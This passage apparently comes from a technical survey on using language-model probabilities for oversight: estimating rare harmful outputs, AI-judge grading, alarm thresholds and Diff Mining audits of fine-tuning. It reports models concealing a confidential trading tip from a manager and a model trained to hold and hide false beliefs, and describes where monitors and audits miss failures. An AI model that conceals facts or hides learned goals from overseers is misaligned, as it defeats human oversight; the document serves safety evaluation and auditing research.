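| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful sample |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
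| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even 10,000 samples can miss a serious risk. If none of them is harmful, the probability of a harmful response could still be as high as about 0.0003 (at 95% confidence), or 300 cases per million queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a behaviour is rare enough, ordinary sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

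Angell and colleagues needed fewer samples because they used importance sampling. They added a vector to the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from this altered model, and gave each harmful response a weight:

weight = probability in the original model ÷ probability in the altered model.

Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in a hundred in the altered one. It appears about 10 times in 1,000 samples from the altered model, and each appearance has a weight of 0.0001, the original probability divided by the altered one. The estimate is 10 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, which is one in a million. In the experiments, the estimates matched those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples.

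The method can fail if the altered model rarely writes some of the original's harmful responses, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose a second harmful response has a probability of one in 100,000 in the original model but only one in a million in the altered one. A run of 1,000 samples will almost always miss it and underestimate the total risk elevenfold. If it does appear, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, roughly 900 times too high. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished responses that look likely to end in the rare event.

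An estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million probability of giving a harmful response to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 0.19.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of queries to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set. They converted each query's failure probability p into a score:

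score = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the worst query's log-probability by the same fraction. For example, if the worst query's probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries, its log-probability has gone from −13.8 to −9.2, a third closer to zero. The forecast is then −6.1 for 10,000 queries and −4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.002 and 0.017.

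The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores. Using 100 to 1,000 test queries about dangerous substances, they forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50.

Most of these tests used the log-probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass. The sentence's probability is only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, because the model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. Forecasts based on these counts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, but the probabilities were much larger, which left less room for error on a log scale. All the forecasts assume that future queries resemble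 the test queries, an assumption attackers can break by changing their approach.

A risk of "one in a million" can also mean that one prompt in a million always causes a failure, or that every prompt causes a failure once in a million responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes methods that look for rare prompts from methods that look for rare responses. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but developers may be able to block the rare prompt in the first, while blocking particular prompts would not help in the second.

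### Grades from an AI judge

Overseers often use one language model to grade another's responses. For each response, a tool can report the grading model's most likely grade or the average of all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4 | 2.90 |
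| Z | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 5 | 3.10 |

By the most likely grade, Z is best and X and Y tie. By the average, X is clearly best.

The average grade usually agrees with people's judgments better than the most likely grade does. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B graded responses one at a time from 1 to 9, the average picked the response people preferred 79.3% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 72.2% for the most likely grade. Much of the difference came from the 35% of pairs whose most likely grades were tied, where the average picked the preferred response 69% of the time.

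Asking the judge for an explanation before grading made its grades more concentrated and often less accurate. With GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the grade fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. But smaller models often needed the explanation when choosing the better of two responses.

The choice of grading scale also matters. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 combinations of judge and dataset. No single scale suited every judge, and each was the best in at least one combination. The average grade beat the most likely grade in most of the valid tests.

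An average also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. If a grade of 1 or 2 means a response is dangerous, the overseer needs the probability of those grades, which is 0.05 for X and 0.35 for both Y and Z. This probability reflects the judge's uncertainty about the grade, and the overseer can treat it as the chance of real danger only if someone has checked the judge's probabilities against known cases.

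### When an alarm threshold changes meaning

In the running example, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and an alarm goes off when the probability of the forbidden action C exceeds 0.1.

| Situation | Probability of C | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C available, temperature 1 | 0.090 | No |
| A unavailable | 0.269 | Yes |
| Another option with the same logit as A | 0.054 | No |
| Temperature 2 | 0.186 | Yes |
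| Temperature 0.5 | 0.016 | No |

None of these changes alters C's logit relative to B's. The alarm should still go off, because the forbidden action does become more or less likely, but this doesn't show that the network's evaluation of C has changed. A tool meant to detect that kind of change could track C's logit minus B's, with the prompt kept the same where possible, because the Jev study found that adding options to a list can shift the odds between the original ones.

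The threshold also has to account for how many decisions the model makes. An agent with a 0.001 chance of taking a forbidden action at each step never triggers the alarm, but it has a 63% chance of taking that action at least once over 1,000 independent steps.

An overseer can review a fixed share of cases instead of setting a threshold. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had models judge whether answers to maths problems were correct, and scored each answer by the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If people review the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, converting the scores to log-odds would select the same answers, because only the order of the scores matters and the conversion preserves it.

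Changing the temperature also keeps requests in the same order when there are only two possible tokens, but may not when there are more. Suppose C has one competing token in one request, with a logit 2 higher, and nine in another, each with the same logit as C. C's probabilities in the two requests are 0.119 and 0.100 at temperature 1, but 0.018 and 0.100 at temperature 0.5, so the second request becomes the riskier one. If every case becomes more dangerous, people with a fixed review budget still review the same number, and the ranking doesn't show the increase.

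Gulati and Wunder also trained a probe on the judge's attention heads. At a 5% review budget, it caught more errors than the "yes" probability in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The judge's activations therefore contained information about errors that was missing from its verdict. The probe did worse on a dataset it had not been trained on, so an overseer would need labelled examples from the intended use.

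### A false answer or a preference for one

A model can sample a false answer even when it assigns the true answer a higher probability. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. He compared the logits of "Yes" and "No" before sampling an answer.

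Both models sometimes gave false answers although their logits favoured the true one. The sampling rules removed unlikely tokens, which made a false answer impossible in all but 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the cases where a false answer was still possible, about one sampled answer in five was false.

Users receive the sampled answer. If a model gives the truth a probability of 0.8 on each of a million questions, users will receive about 200,000 false answers, even though the true answer is the most probable one every time.

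The distribution is the better guide to the model's disposition and to how to fix the problem. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts this model's false answers from 20% to 6%, but raises them from 60% to 69% for a model that gives the truth a probability of only 0.4. Shkolnikov classifies preferences by which logit is higher, but an overseer also needs the probabilities. Models that give the truth probabilities of 0.8 and 0.999 both favour it, but the first answers falsely 200 times as often.

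A random draw can also have lasting effects. In another experiment, Shkolnikov let sampling pick a number and left it in the conversation. The model's later answers favoured that number about 99% of the time. A sampled false statement could similarly influence the rest of a conversation, even if the model had originally favoured the truth.

A model may favour a false answer only because it has miscounted. To test whether misleading someone was part of the reason, Shkolnikov had the models play a trading system that had used a confidential tip. The probability of concealing the tip rather than admitting it was higher when the manager asking about the trade did not already know about the tip than when the manager did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Comparing the two situations gives evidence about a model's disposition that a single false answer cannot provide.

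For Gemma, the effect was 59 points with positively worded questions and 8 points with negatively worded ones. The probability scale might account for much of that gap. The same 2.7-nat shift in log-odds can move a probability from 0.205 to 0.795 (59 points) or from 0.006 to 0.083 (8 points). Reporting log-odds would show whether the wording changed the strength of the effect or only the starting probability.

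### Finding out what fine-tuning taught

An auditor may want to know what a model learned in fine-tuning without knowing what to ask it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the fine-tuned model with the original on ordinary web text:

1. Run both models on the same text and subtract the original's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's.
2. At each position, list the K tokens whose logits rose most, typically 100.
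3. Count how often each token appears on these lists.

The counts cover 30,000 predictions, from the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of them, by 2.94 on average. That increase multiplies the odds of "cake" about 19-fold relative to a token whose logit did not change. If "cake" started with a probability of one in 100 million, no user would notice the change, but the pattern reveals the subject of the training.

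Kocher and colleagues mixed the baking documents with up to twice as much ordinary text to make the subject harder to detect. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on activations, and an AI agent identified the subject better from Diff Mining's tokens.

They also tested a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then hide, 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Words for colours appeared on Spanish and other non-English text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. But "chocolate" indicates only a topic, and an auditor without the list of beliefs would still have to work out what the model had learned about it.

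Raw logits are a risky basis for such comparisons because adding the same constant to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift doesn't affect the top-K counts, since the same tokens still rise most, but it can affect some of the alternatives that Kocher and colleagues tried.

Suppose token u's logit changes by 5, 1 and 1 at three positions, and token v's by −1, 2 and 2. If every logit also shifts by 2 at the first position, 10 at the second and −9 at the third, the changes become 7, 11 and −8 for u, and 1, 12 and −7 for v.

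| Statistic | Original (u, v) | After the shifts (u, v) | Does the ranking always survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times in the top K, with K = 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Yes |
| Mean change | 2.33, 1.00 | 3.33, 2.00 | Yes |
| Median change | 1, 2 | 7, 1 | No |
| Share of positions with a rise | 100%, 67% | 67%, 67% | No |

The shifts don't change how tokens compare by mean, because they move every token's mean by the same amount, here 1. A token's median can come from a different position after the shifts, and its share of rises depends on where zero is. However, a statistic can be unaffected by shifts and still not be useful. Kocher and colleagues got noisy results or none from the mean, but found many relevant tokens using the share of rises.

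They also used non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens that rise together, which separated baking from programming in a model trained on both. This method sets negative changes to zero and uses the sizes of the rest, so a shared shift can change the groups. Using log-probabilities would remove this dependence, and the share of rises would then mean the share of positions where the token became more probable.

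### When the logits are hidden

Companies that offer models through an API often return only text, or log-probabilities for only a few top tokens. Full log-probabilities are enough for Diff Mining's top-K counts, because the normalising term is just another shift shared by all tokens. Kocher and colleagues argue more broadly that the method depends only on ranks and so works after any transformation that preserves order, but this is true only if the transformation comes after the subtraction. Otherwise the ranks can change. For example, if one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and another's from 0.3 to 0.4, the first rises more in log-probability but less in probability.

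An auditor can still put limits on the values that a short list leaves out. If the fine-tuned model gives "cake" a log-probability of −3 and the original model's list ends at −5 without including "cake", its log-probability must have risen by at least 2 nats. But if the two models' lists hardly overlap, the auditor can't rank most of the changes.

For an AI judge, the average grade provides most of the benefit of access to probabilities. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues combined the grades of six judges and measured the rank correlation with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.263 using only the most likely grades, 0.367 with the average grades added, and 0.378 with further summaries of the probabilities. An overseer who sees only text can estimate the average by asking the judge repeatedly. With 25 samples, the estimate for response Y above would typically be off by about 0.3 of a grade.

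Rare behaviour is much harder to measure from text alone. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. With ordinary sampling, auditors would need about three million responses with no failures to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the probability is below one in a million.
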